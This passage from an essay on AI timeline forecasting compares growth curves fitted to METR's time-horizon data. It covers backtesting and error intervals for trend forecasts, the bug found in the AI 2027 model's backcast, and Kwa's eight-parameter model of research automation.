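| −2 | 37 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 1 | 46 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 2 | 4.2 hours | 15 hours |
| 3 | 27 hours | 680 hours |
| 4 | 197 hours | 1.6 million hours |
| 4.6 | 690 hours | Infinite |

Over the six years of data, the curves never differ by more than 15%. Each has three parameters, so penalizing extra parameters does not help choose between them. But shortly before 2030, one curve reaches infinity while the other is at about four months of human work.

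It would take about two years of new measurements to tell these curves apart. After one year, their horizons differ by a factor of 1.4, which is less than the uncertainty in METR's measurement of a single model, usually a factor of two in each direction. After two years, the horizons differ by a factor of 3.4, and the doubling time is 4.7 months on the quadratic and 2.7 months on the curve with an end date. By then, the faster curve is within a year of reaching four-month horizons.

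The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the past data but lead to different conclusions. It bases its case for superexponential growth on conceptual arguments rather than on the fit. It thinks the slight upward bend in METR's data is weak evidence by comparison, because the points are few and noisy and come from three sets of tasks joined together. This position is consistent, but it means the superexponential curve's good fit to the past doesn't count in its favour.

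titotal concluded that Kwa and colleagues were right not to fit anything more complicated than an exponential to so few points. Their choice avoids a badly estimated third parameter, but the data support extending the exponential to 2030 no better than they support the two alternatives.

### Moss's four trajectories

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) compared growth curves using the results on individual tasks instead of a single horizon for each AI. Moss used item response theory, which test designers use to score exams whose questions vary in difficulty. It assigns each AI an ability score and each task a difficulty. A task's difficulty depends partly on how long the task takes people, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss assumed that ability follows a curve over time, and estimated the curve, the abilities and the difficulties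 together.

Moss tried four curves for ability. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic corresponds to the second candidate above. A power law can bend in either direction, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fit METR's January 2026 data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The table shows each curve's forecast for when the 50% horizon will reach one month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals. If the model is right, each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true date. Moss uses 125 years as an example threshold for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder.

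| Ability curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

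The mean dates for the straight line and the quadratic differ by ten months at the one-month mark and by two and a half years at the 125-year mark. Each interval is conditional on its curve being correct, so none includes uncertainty about which curve to use. Moss treated the human times as exact and warns that this also makes the intervals too narrow.

A fifth curve had a finite end date, like the one in AI 2027. Moss found that the data hardly changed the prior distribution for the end date, so an end date from this kind of fit mostly reflects what the forecaster assumed beforehand.

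In the comments, a METR researcher pointed out that METR's data goes back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data. The curves' scores became even closer, although no single smooth curve closely fitted the kink in the trend around mid-2024.

Moss also gives a case where the level of the horizons changes but the trend doesn't. An 80% horizon can be defined for a task of average difficulty for its length or for a random task of that length. In Moss's model, the horizon for random tasks is about a tenth as long, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. Switching to random tasks delays the 125-year horizon by 20 months on the straight line but by only ten on the quadratic, because later doublings are faster on the quadratic. The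 size of this gap is disputed. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's own, while Moss's were far shorter than METR's.

### What leave-one-out scores test

Moss compared the four curves by leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates the probability each curve would have given to each result if it had been fitted to all the others. A curve's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and the four scores differed by at most about 6 points.

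The test penalizes overfitting and can also detect a curve that has the wrong shape over the period the data covers. For example, a curve that put GPT-4's ability far too high would predict GPT-4's results poorly.

Predicting a missing result from the rest of the data hardly tests extrapolation. Suppose the missing result is GPT-5's performance on one task. The data still include its performance on the other tasks, as well as results for models released shortly before and after it. Together these show how able GPT-5 is, so all four curves give similar predictions. Much of the score depends on how well the statistical model describes task difficulty, and that part is the same for every curve.

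The four curves agree up to 2026 and separate afterwards, so their scores should be similar. A forecaster cannot reject any of the four on this evidence, but that doesn't make them equally likely.

### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

A logistic curve far below its ceiling is almost an exponential:

C / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) ≈ C × e^(r(t − m))

Doubling the ceiling C and moving the inflection m later by one doubling time leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Early data therefore determine the growth rate r and one combination of C and m, but not C itself.

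The logistic falls below the exponential by a proportion equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 5% lower at 5% of the ceiling and 50% lower at the inflection point. A factor-of-two error in a single model's horizon is as large as the gap between the curves at the inflection point. Averaging over several models would reveal the bend somewhat sooner if their errors were independent.

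titotal argues that it is mostly impossible to predict where a logistic curve will level off until the data have clearly passed its inflection point. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore had to assume a ceiling for RE-Bench scores. Their ceiling of 2.0 puts the inflection point at 1.0, and the best AI had reached only about 0.6.

A low ceiling affects the forecast date much more than a high one. The table shows the wait until the score reaches the target of 1.5, relative to the wait with a ceiling of 2.0, with the present score and its growth rate held fixed.

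| Assumed ceiling | Relative wait for a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.92 |
| 2.0 | 1 |
| 1.75 | 1.18 |
| 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1.51 | 2.4 |
| 1.4 | Never |

The wait changes little between 1.75 and 2.25, the range that Lifland and Jurkovic checked, but it rises steeply as the ceiling approaches 1.5.

### A slowdown that isn't a plateau

Epidemiologists faced a similar problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments wanted to know whether a slowdown in new infections meant the peak was near. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks after the lockdown began. Their model divides people into susceptible, confined, infected, and recovered or dead. People enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another, and those who leave either have essential jobs or are breaking the rules.

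The fitted curve matched the data well, and growth had visibly slowed. But the 95% interval for the future ranged from the epidemic flattening to exponential growth at a slower rate. Only 26% of the parameter values that fitted the data led to a peak. Spain reached a peak around 18 April, but the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak doesn't show that 26% was too low for the original measures.

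An epidemic that slows after a lockdown may still be growing or may start to shrink, because the lockdown replaces one exponential with another that can go either way. With Castro and colleagues' median parameter values, the doubling time rises from 1.7 days to an eventual 31 days. The curve bends strongly during this change, but the epidemic keeps growing until it runs out of people to infect.

Better data would not have solved the problem. The researchers generated noise-free observations from those same parameters, under which the lockdown fails, and fitted the model to the growth phase. The range of possible futures was still wide, and the fit gave the lockdown a 3% chance of succeeding. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

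They also point out that a logistic curve cannot represent growth that slows without stopping. Fitting one assumes that any slowdown leads to a ceiling. If METR's horizons began to double once a year instead of every few months, a logistic fit would predict a plateau even though growth was still exponential, and the plateau's height would depend mostly on the last few data points.

The comparison with AI is limited. Errors in forecasting Spain's epidemic grew much faster than they do in a time-horizon forecast, because infections were doubling within days and people were changing their behaviour in response.

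### A logistic fit to METR's horizons

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a plateau as well as they supported exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues had tried a logistic curve and reported an inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and found that the inflection had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

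The two teams probably disagree about the date largely because of how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. They minimized squared errors in minutes, while METR's trend line minimizes squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The typical error of their logistic was about 5 minutes, against 18 minutes for METR's exponential. An error of 5 minutes is small for a model with a horizon of two hours but enormous for GPT-2, whose horizon was 2 seconds. Fitting in minutes therefore gives the early exponential growth almost no influence on the curve compared with the newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the errors is unfair to METR's curve, which was not chosen to minimize errors in minutes, and that they measured every error on the data they used for fitting.

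A second model includes a mechanism for the growth. It treats an AI's horizon as the product of two factors, each of which follows its own logistic curve. One is base ability, which comes from training on ever more data, and the other is reasoning, which companies began to train explicitly in 2024. The product of several logistic curves can grow exponentially for a long time, because a new technology takes off as an older one levels off. Once the last curve passes its inflection, growth slows to a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives. The fit put the inflection for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

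Later measurements are strong evidence against the single logistic. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which this fit places in June 2025. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 138 minutes in August 2025, so the curve was near two hours in June and should level off at roughly four hours. The table compares that ceiling with METR's estimates.

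| Model | METR's 50% horizon | Multiple of a four-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours (original tasks) | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours | At least 4 |

The first row alone would not refute the curve, because METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on its newer tasks starts below three hours. The later two rows are much stronger evidence against it. METR's correction for noisy task lengths lowered the Opus 4.6 estimate to 7 hours 38 minutes, still almost twice the ceiling. Switching to the newer tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, too little to explain a fourfold excess. METR published the figure for Mythos Preview in May 2026, three months after the paper.

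The same measurements were also above METR's long-run exponential. A horizon that started at GPT-5's 138 minutes and doubled every 196 days would have reached only about seven hours by early July 2026, but Mythos Preview's horizon was already more than twice that in March. So the measurements exceeded the four-hour ceiling, but they don't confirm the seven-month doubling time.

The two-part model is harder to judge because it predicts a plateau only after mid-2026. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May, so for several months it could not have distinguished a plateau at 20 hours from continued growth. That test requires longer tasks, such as those METR added in November. Ge and colleagues describe their model as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and say the central question is whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning.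 Fitting the curve does not settle that question, and a logistic with a higher ceiling could still fit all the measurements so far.

### The population curve that ended in November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster of the University of Illinois and two of his students published a growth curve with a finite end date, which has since passed. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years. As Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) explains, they assumed that people cooperate better as their numbers grow, so that a larger population also grows faster. Their best fit was

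population = 179 billion / (years left until 13 November 2026)^0.99

The end date was uncertain by 5.5 years in either direction, and the curve typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%. It belongs to the same family as the AI 2027 curve, but its α is about 0.5 instead of 0.1, so each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before.

The table compares the curve's values for the middle of each year with United Nations estimates.

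| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Curve divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.90 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 1.14 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 |

On 13 November 2026 the formula gave an infinite population, and the real one was about 8.3 billion.

Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the curve was consistently more accurate than conventional demographic projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the population began to fall behind the curve only around 1993, halfway between the curve's publication and its end date.

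The assumption behind the curve had failed much earlier. The curve implied that population growth would rise from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3% in 1993. Growth instead peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports, and birth rates have since fallen by more than half. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster had described the pattern correctly just as it was ending.

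Despite this failure, the population totals agreed well with the curve for thirty years, until the 1990s, because the real population started above the curve and at first grew faster than it. Forecasters could have found the problem in the 1970s by checking whether growth was still accelerating.

Forecasters can apply the same check to the AI 2027 curve. With an α of 0.1, the doubling time should fall by 41% over five doublings, whatever the current horizon. A new model whose horizon is close to the curve is weaker evidence, because a period of fast growth at a constant rate can produce the same horizon. However, doubling times are harder to measure than horizons, because each estimate needs several models and an error in the newest model's horizon can change the estimate considerably.

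## Testing a model on past data and setting its error range

Leave-one-out scores could not distinguish between Moss's growth curves because predicting a single omitted point hardly involves extrapolation. In a rolling test, the forecaster fits the curve using only the data available at a past date, extends it, compares the result with what happened next, and repeats this from other dates. The typical error at each forecast horizon helps the forecaster decide how wide to make today's interval.

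### The procedure

1. Choose a past date and remove all later data.
2. Fit the model to what remains, using the same rules as for today's forecast.
3. Forecast one year ahead, two years ahead, and so on until the data run out.
4. Record each error, in logarithms if the quantity grows exponentially.
5. Move the date forward by a year and repeat.

With 20 yearly values, a forecaster who always fits the model to the latest six can make 105 forecasts. Fourteen of them are for one year ahead, but only one is for 14 years ahead.

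Forecasters can easily use later information by accident when they test a model on past data. Statistical agencies revise their figures, so a fair test uses the numbers as first published. A forecaster who chose the type of curve after seeing the whole series has also used the later data, even if every fit leaves those data out. Trying many models until one passes the test also uses the later data.

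### From past errors to an interval

For an 80% interval five years ahead, the forecaster takes the 10th and 90th percentiles of the errors in past five-year-ahead forecasts and applies them to today's forecast. Suppose one past forecast in ten was more than three times the actual value, and one in ten was less than half the actual value. A forecast of 100 then gets an interval from 33 to 200.

The error range must be based on the model's errors on data not used to fit it. A curve is usually closer to the points it was fitted to than to new ones, and several studies cited in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) found that error ranges based on the fitted points are too narrow.

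To check coverage, the forecaster goes back to each past date, builds the interval from the errors already known by then, and counts how often the later outcome fell inside. This check needs many forecasts to be reliable, because even perfectly calibrated 80% intervals will contain seven or fewer of ten independent outcomes about a third of the time.

Overlapping forecasts are not independent. Ten-year forecasts made in 2000 and 2001 share nine years, so a single unexpected event can make both wrong. Forecasters therefore can't use one short series to check whether long-range intervals are the right width, but they can pool errors from many series to do so.

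### Six formulas and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran rolling tests on the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Each cost series covered 10 to 39 years. At every past date, they fitted six formulas to all the earlier data and forecast the later costs.

| Formula | What cost depends on | Accuracy on later data |
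|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Cumulative production | Best |
| Wright's law with a lag | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright's law |
| Moore's law | Time | Slightly worse at long forecast horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short forecast horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long forecast horizons |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Large, inconsistent errors |

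Moore's law here means that cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law that it falls by a fixed percentage whenever cumulative production doubles. Nordhaus's formula combines the two. It fitted past costs well but predicted later ones so badly that the researchers dropped it from their statistical comparison. They attribute its poor predictions to overfitting, and they think the extra parameter also explains the Sinclair formula's long-range errors.

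Wright's and Moore's laws were almost equally accurate because production usually grew exponentially. When production grows this way, cost falls exponentially under both laws. The database had too few cases of production growing differently to show which law is right.

The accuracy of the forecasts varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the five remaining formulas. A forecaster deciding how far to trust a trend may therefore learn more from how irregular the trend has been than from comparing reasonable formulas. The error range also widened quickly for years further ahead. Using data to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

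### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for how these errors grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. Each shock permanently shifts later costs. If costs instead scattered independently around a fixed line, an unusually high value one year wouldn't affect the next year's value. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

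Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the trend, then extends it τ years from the latest value. The forecast error has two parts:

error = τ × (error in the estimated trend) + sum of τ future shocks

The future shocks have a total variance of τK². The average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two gives

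variance = K²( τ + τ²/m )

With six yearly changes and a forecast six years ahead, the variance is K²(6 + 36/6), or 12K². If the forecaster knew the trend exactly, the variance would be 6K², so uncertainty about the trend doubles it. The table shows the two parts of the variance for other forecast distances, still with m = 6.

| Years ahead | Variance from future shocks | Variance from the estimated trend | Standard error |
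|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0K² | 0.2K² | 1.1K |
| 3 | 3.0K² | 1.5K² | 2.1K |
| 6 | 6.0K² | 6.0K² | 3.5K |
| 12 | 12.0K² | 24.0K² | 6.0K |

Measuring more often over the same six years does not reduce this variance. With quarterly data, m and τ both become 24, but the shock variance per quarter is K²/4, so the total is still 12K². The average change depends only on the first and last values, so extra measurements in between improve only the estimate of K.

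Because the forecaster also has to estimate K, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 5/3 when m is 6. The errors then follow a Student distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. They attributed this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Their data series were too short to estimate the strength of the autocorrelation for each technology, so they used a single value for all of them.

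The value that best matched the errors was 0.63. With it, the pooled errors followed the predicted distribution about as closely as errors did in simulated data with the same overlaps between forecasts. Averaging the separate estimates for each technology gave only 0.25, too low to explain the errors.

This test is good evidence that forecasters can estimate the likely error of a simple trend, with two qualifications. First, the researchers chose 0.63 to match the errors, so they did not independently test the overall width of the intervals. The fit of that one value at 20 different forecast horizons is stronger evidence. Second, the researchers excluded 13 of their original 66 technologies because the full record showed no statistically significant improvement. These included nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which trends would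 fail, so the test may understate the risk of failure.

The forecasts also became more accurate as the researchers lengthened the data window from 4 yearly changes to 16, so a long-run rate usually predicted technology costs better than a recent one. For solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year, the researchers used 33 yearly changes and estimated a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013.

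### A short AI series

METR's data from 2019 to 2025 provide seven yearly values, or six changes. If every fit uses at least three changes, a rolling test yields only six forecasts: three for one year ahead, two for two years and one for three years. This test cannot evaluate a six-year forecast.

A rough version of the test, using the horizons given earlier, shows how large the errors can be. Each row forecasts the horizon for November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes. The forecast starts from a model's horizon at release and continues the average growth rate between GPT-2, which had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, and that model.

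| Date of forecast | Latest horizon | Average doubling time | Forecast for November 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (GPT-4) | 3.5 minutes | 7.3 months | 73 minutes | 2.1 doublings |
| November 2023 (second GPT-4) | 3.6 minutes | 8.4 months | 26 minutes | 3.6 doublings |
| May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 5 minutes | 8.7 months | 21 minutes | 3.9 doublings |

All three forecasts were far too low because growth was very fast after May 2024. They all cover that period, so their errors reflect one large surprise rather than three. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because METR introduced the time horizon metric only in 2025.

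AI forecasters have so few errors of their own that they have to use errors from other technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K was 0.35 to 0.55 doublings a year for transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes, and 1.2 for DNA sequencing, which improved fastest. Faster-improving technologies were generally noisier, and METR's horizons have grown faster than any of the 53 technologies improved.

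The next table assumes a K of one doubling a year and six yearly changes as data. It shows how the 80% interval for a horizon six years ahead widens as the forecaster includes more sources of error.

| Errors included | Interval in doublings | Factor in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks | ±3.1 | 9 |
| Also the estimated trend | ±4.4 | 22 |
| Also the estimated K | ±5.1 | 35 |
| Also autocorrelation of 0.63 | ±6.6 | About 100 |

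At 207 days per doubling, the widest interval extends roughly 3.8 years either side of the central date for reaching a given horizon, compared with 1.8 years when only future shocks are included. The last row is approximate because the formula for autocorrelated shocks is inaccurate with so few data points. These intervals assume that the average growth rate doesn't change. For the May 2024 forecast, a K of one doubling gives a standard error of only 1.4 doublings before adjusting for autocorrelation. The actual error was almost three times that, so either K should be higher or the trend had changed.

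### Separating a wrong model from wrong inputs

Some models need a forecast of another quantity. To predict a cost for 2035 with Wright's law, for example, a forecaster has to predict how much companies will produce by then. If the cost forecast turns out to be wrong, the forecaster can rerun the original model with the actual production figures. Any error that remains comes from the model, including its parameters, and the difference between the two forecasts is the effect of the wrong production forecast.

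Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, and a forecaster expects three doublings in ten years. The forecaster would then predict that cost will fall to 51% of its present level. If production instead doubles five times and cost falls to 33%, the forecast was badly wrong because the forecaster underestimated production. The model was still right, since five reductions of 20% give 33%.

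Zeke Hausfather and colleagues made a similar comparison for 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (2020). Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. A climate model calculates the warming that results from greenhouse gases and other influences, but its users have to guess future emissions. When the researchers compared warming relative to the change in these influences, which largely removes the effect of wrong guesses, 14 projections were consistent.

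*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports rolling tests of Wright's law on 51 products and technologies, using the true future production figures. Wright's law performed only about as well as Moore's law, which uses only the date, because production had mostly grown at a steady rate. Lafond and colleagues still consider Wright's law more useful for policy if production causes costs to fall, since it can predict the effect of producing more.

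The AI Futures Model has the same two layers, because its dates depend on how fast effective compute grows. If an Automated Coder arrives late, the forecasters can check whether effective compute grew more slowly than they expected or whether the coder needed more of it. They can only do this afterwards, so someone who has to act on the date in advance needs an interval that covers both sources of error.

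### The AI 2027 backcast

A backcast is a less demanding test than a rolling test. The forecaster sets the parameters using everything known today, then runs the model backwards. A poor match with history can reveal a mistake, but a good match is only weak evidence that the model forecasts well, because the parameters may already reflect that history.

The AI Futures Project published the AI 2027 timelines model without running a backcast. titotal ran one by making the program step backwards in time. titotal argued that 2025 is not a special year, so a simulation started in 2022 should give the same relative research speeds.

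The program expressed the speed of AI research as a multiple of its speed without AI help, and set it at about 1.1 for 2025. With Jurkovic's central settings, the backcast put the 2022 speed at around 0.6. titotal calculated that research would have become 66% faster in three years, which strictly implies a 2022 speed of 0.66. But Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. A speed below 1 is also impossible by definition, since it would mean that AI had slowed research down.

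The backcast also fitted past time horizons poorly. The superexponential curve didn't match METR's measurements at all once titotal included the changing research speed. The exponential curve came closer, though titotal didn't consider it a strong fit. titotal assumed most of the measurements would still fall within the model's 80% interval, but objected that real data shouldn't be an edge case of a model.

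Much of the problem came from a bug in how the program filled in research speeds between 2025 and the arrival of a superhuman coder. For Lifland's settings, the speed of algorithmic progress was supposed to rise from 1.1 to 8.5. The program multiplied the whole speed by a constant factor for each unit of progress. Lifland had meant to multiply only the part above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, because he thought going from a 10% speed-up to 20% was about as hard as going from 20% to 40%. The table shows the speeds under both rules at different points, with negative percentages for the past.

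| Progress from 2025 to a superhuman coder | Speed as coded | Speed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| −50% | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| −25% | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The two rules agree at the start and the end, where the forecasters had entered their estimates, so checking those values could not expose the bug. In between, the coded rule made research too fast. Correcting it moved the median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder about nine months later, according to the AI Futures Project. When the model is run backwards, the coded speed falls below 1, and the project says it would have noticed and fixed the bug if it had tested this backcast before publication.

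The correction also changed which curve fitted the past better. The next table shows the 80% horizons that AI 2027's central settings imply for past dates if research speed is constant, as it nearly is in the corrected program. The last column starts from the same 15-minute horizon and projects backward using METR's seven-month doubling time.

| Years before the start | Exponential, 4.5-month doubling | Superexponential | Seven-month doubling |
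|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 seconds | 54 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 4 | 0.6 seconds | 7.6 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
| 6 | 0.01 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

The exponential curve drops too quickly going back in time because its doubling time is much shorter than the historical one. The bug had partly hidden this by slowing down past research. With the bug fixed, the exponential fits the three earliest measurements worse and those since 2024 better, while the superexponential fits well overall. The project attributes much of that fit to luck, since nobody had checked it beforehand.

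The AI Futures Project argues that a poor fit to the earliest models should carry little weight. METR measured those models on very short tasks, which differ in kind from its later ones. The project thinks GPT-3's 80% horizon should be essentially zero rather than 2 seconds. A forecaster who thinks growth recently sped up should also expect the new rate to fit earlier years badly.

titotal had already objected to a published chart that left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, asking why 2 seconds should be meaningless when 8 seconds, the figure for GPT-3.5, is not. Including the two models also made the project's curve look worse. There are good reasons to give noisy measurements less weight, but the forecaster should set the weights before seeing which curve they favour. Discounting the early points also leaves only a few years of data, in which the exponential and superexponential curves are hard to tell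 apart. The backcast was therefore much better at finding a programming error than at showing which curve to use.

### What past data cannot test

The project also compared its corrected research speeds with history, but it had only six people's estimates of how much past AI models had helped, not measurements. Kwa describes a similar problem in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He would like to test his eight-parameter model on data from before 2026, but says this is probably not feasible because AI automated very little research before 2025.

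Kwa's model shows why early data are uninformative. If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks much faster than people, and people still have to do the rest, the work speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Raising f from 0% to 5% makes the work about 5% faster, but raising f from 90% to 95% doubles its speed. Forecasters can still test parts of such a model, for example by comparing the speed-up it implies for a given year with the result of a randomized trial. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times.

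Many parameters in these models come from judgement, so it would also help to know how accurate long-range judgements have been. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by Luke Muehlhauser for Open Philanthropy, found little useful evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Many old forecasts were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 did not specify how accurate they had to be. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with.

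Even precise forecasts can be hard to score fairly. In 1978, someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which is fairly close. But a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy counted the forecast as wrong because employment had reached the predicted level around 1985 rather than in 1990. Similarly, the same error in a time-horizon forecast can be scored as a few doublings or as a couple of years.

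The political scientist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking experts precise questions and recording their probabilities. In his 2005 results, stated probabilities typically differed from actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead and 16 points for longer ones. These longer forecasts mostly covered three to five years, and very few ten-year forecasts had come due, so the results can't show how accurate judgement is over a decade or more.

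## Choosing and combining models when all are flawed

The backcast exposed an error in the AI 2027 program, but that isn't a reason to trust a different forecast. Evidence against one model supports another only if the other explains the same evidence better. For example, someone who rejects AI 2027's superexponential curve because nobody has measured d has the same problem if they extend METR's straight line to 2035 instead, because that assumes d is exactly 1.

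### Fair comparisons

Two models are alternatives only if they forecast the same event. AI 2027's superhuman coder has to be much faster and cheaper than human engineers, while the AI Futures Model's Automated Coder only has to replace a company's coding staff, so part of any gap between their dates comes from the different definitions.

A fair comparison also requires models with the same data cut-off. The AI 2027 model dates from April 2025 and its successor from December 2025, after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. If the successor predicts 2026 better, the reason could be its design or the eight extra months of data. To tell which, forecasters would have to re-estimate both models using only data available in April 2025.

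Forecasters need to score both models with the same error measure, preferably one they chose in advance. For example, the logistic curve that put the inflection point of METR's trend in June 2025 looked good partly because its makers measured errors in minutes instead of doublings.

Finally, the comparison should include a naive baseline, which is a forecast that anyone could make without a model. The skill score measures improvement over it:

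skill = 1 − ( average error of the model / average error of the baseline )

A perfect model has a skill of 1, one that matches the baseline has 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. Google Flu Trends had a skill of −0.9 because its average error was 0.38 points, compared with 0.20 for the baseline of assuming that next week will equal this week.

The choice of baseline matters. Suppose AI time horizons double three times in a year. The table shows the scores of four forecasts made at the start of that year.

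| Forecast | Doublings predicted | Error in doublings | Skill against no change | Skill against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | −1.43 |
| Trend, 207 days per doubling | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Model A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| Model B | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Model A looks useful compared with a forecast of no change, but extending the old trend would have been more accurate. The trend is the right baseline for a quantity that has grown for years. One year is also far too little to rank the models, because a single surprise affects every forecast.

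No AI timelines model can yet be scored on its predicted date for full automation. But the AI Futures Project points out that its simulations also predict time horizons and coding speed-ups along the way, which can be checked much sooner.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa's note for METR, published in February 2026, describes a model similar to the AI Futures Model but simpler, with 8 parameters instead of 33. He wanted a model that was easier to understand and less sensitive to d, and he built it and wrote it up in about 15 hours.

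The first equation gives the rate at which software efficiency, S, improves:

S′ = ( L / (1 − f) )^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so their labour per task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). The exponents α and ζ set how strongly labour and computing power raise research output. A positive β means each further percentage gain in software takes more research than the last. If β were zero, constant research output would improve software by the same percentage every year.

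The second equation turns better AI into more automation:

f = σ( v × ( log(C × S) − log E ) )

C × S is effective compute, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research tasks, and σ is the logistic function. The parameter v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute, which must grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise f from 50% to 73%. The equations form a loop in which better software automates more research, which improves software faster.

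Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses, drawn from other timelines models and from asking around:

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of research tasks automated, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of that sum, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human research labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
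| Computing power | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then 2 times a year in 2030, slowing to 1.25 times by 2058 |

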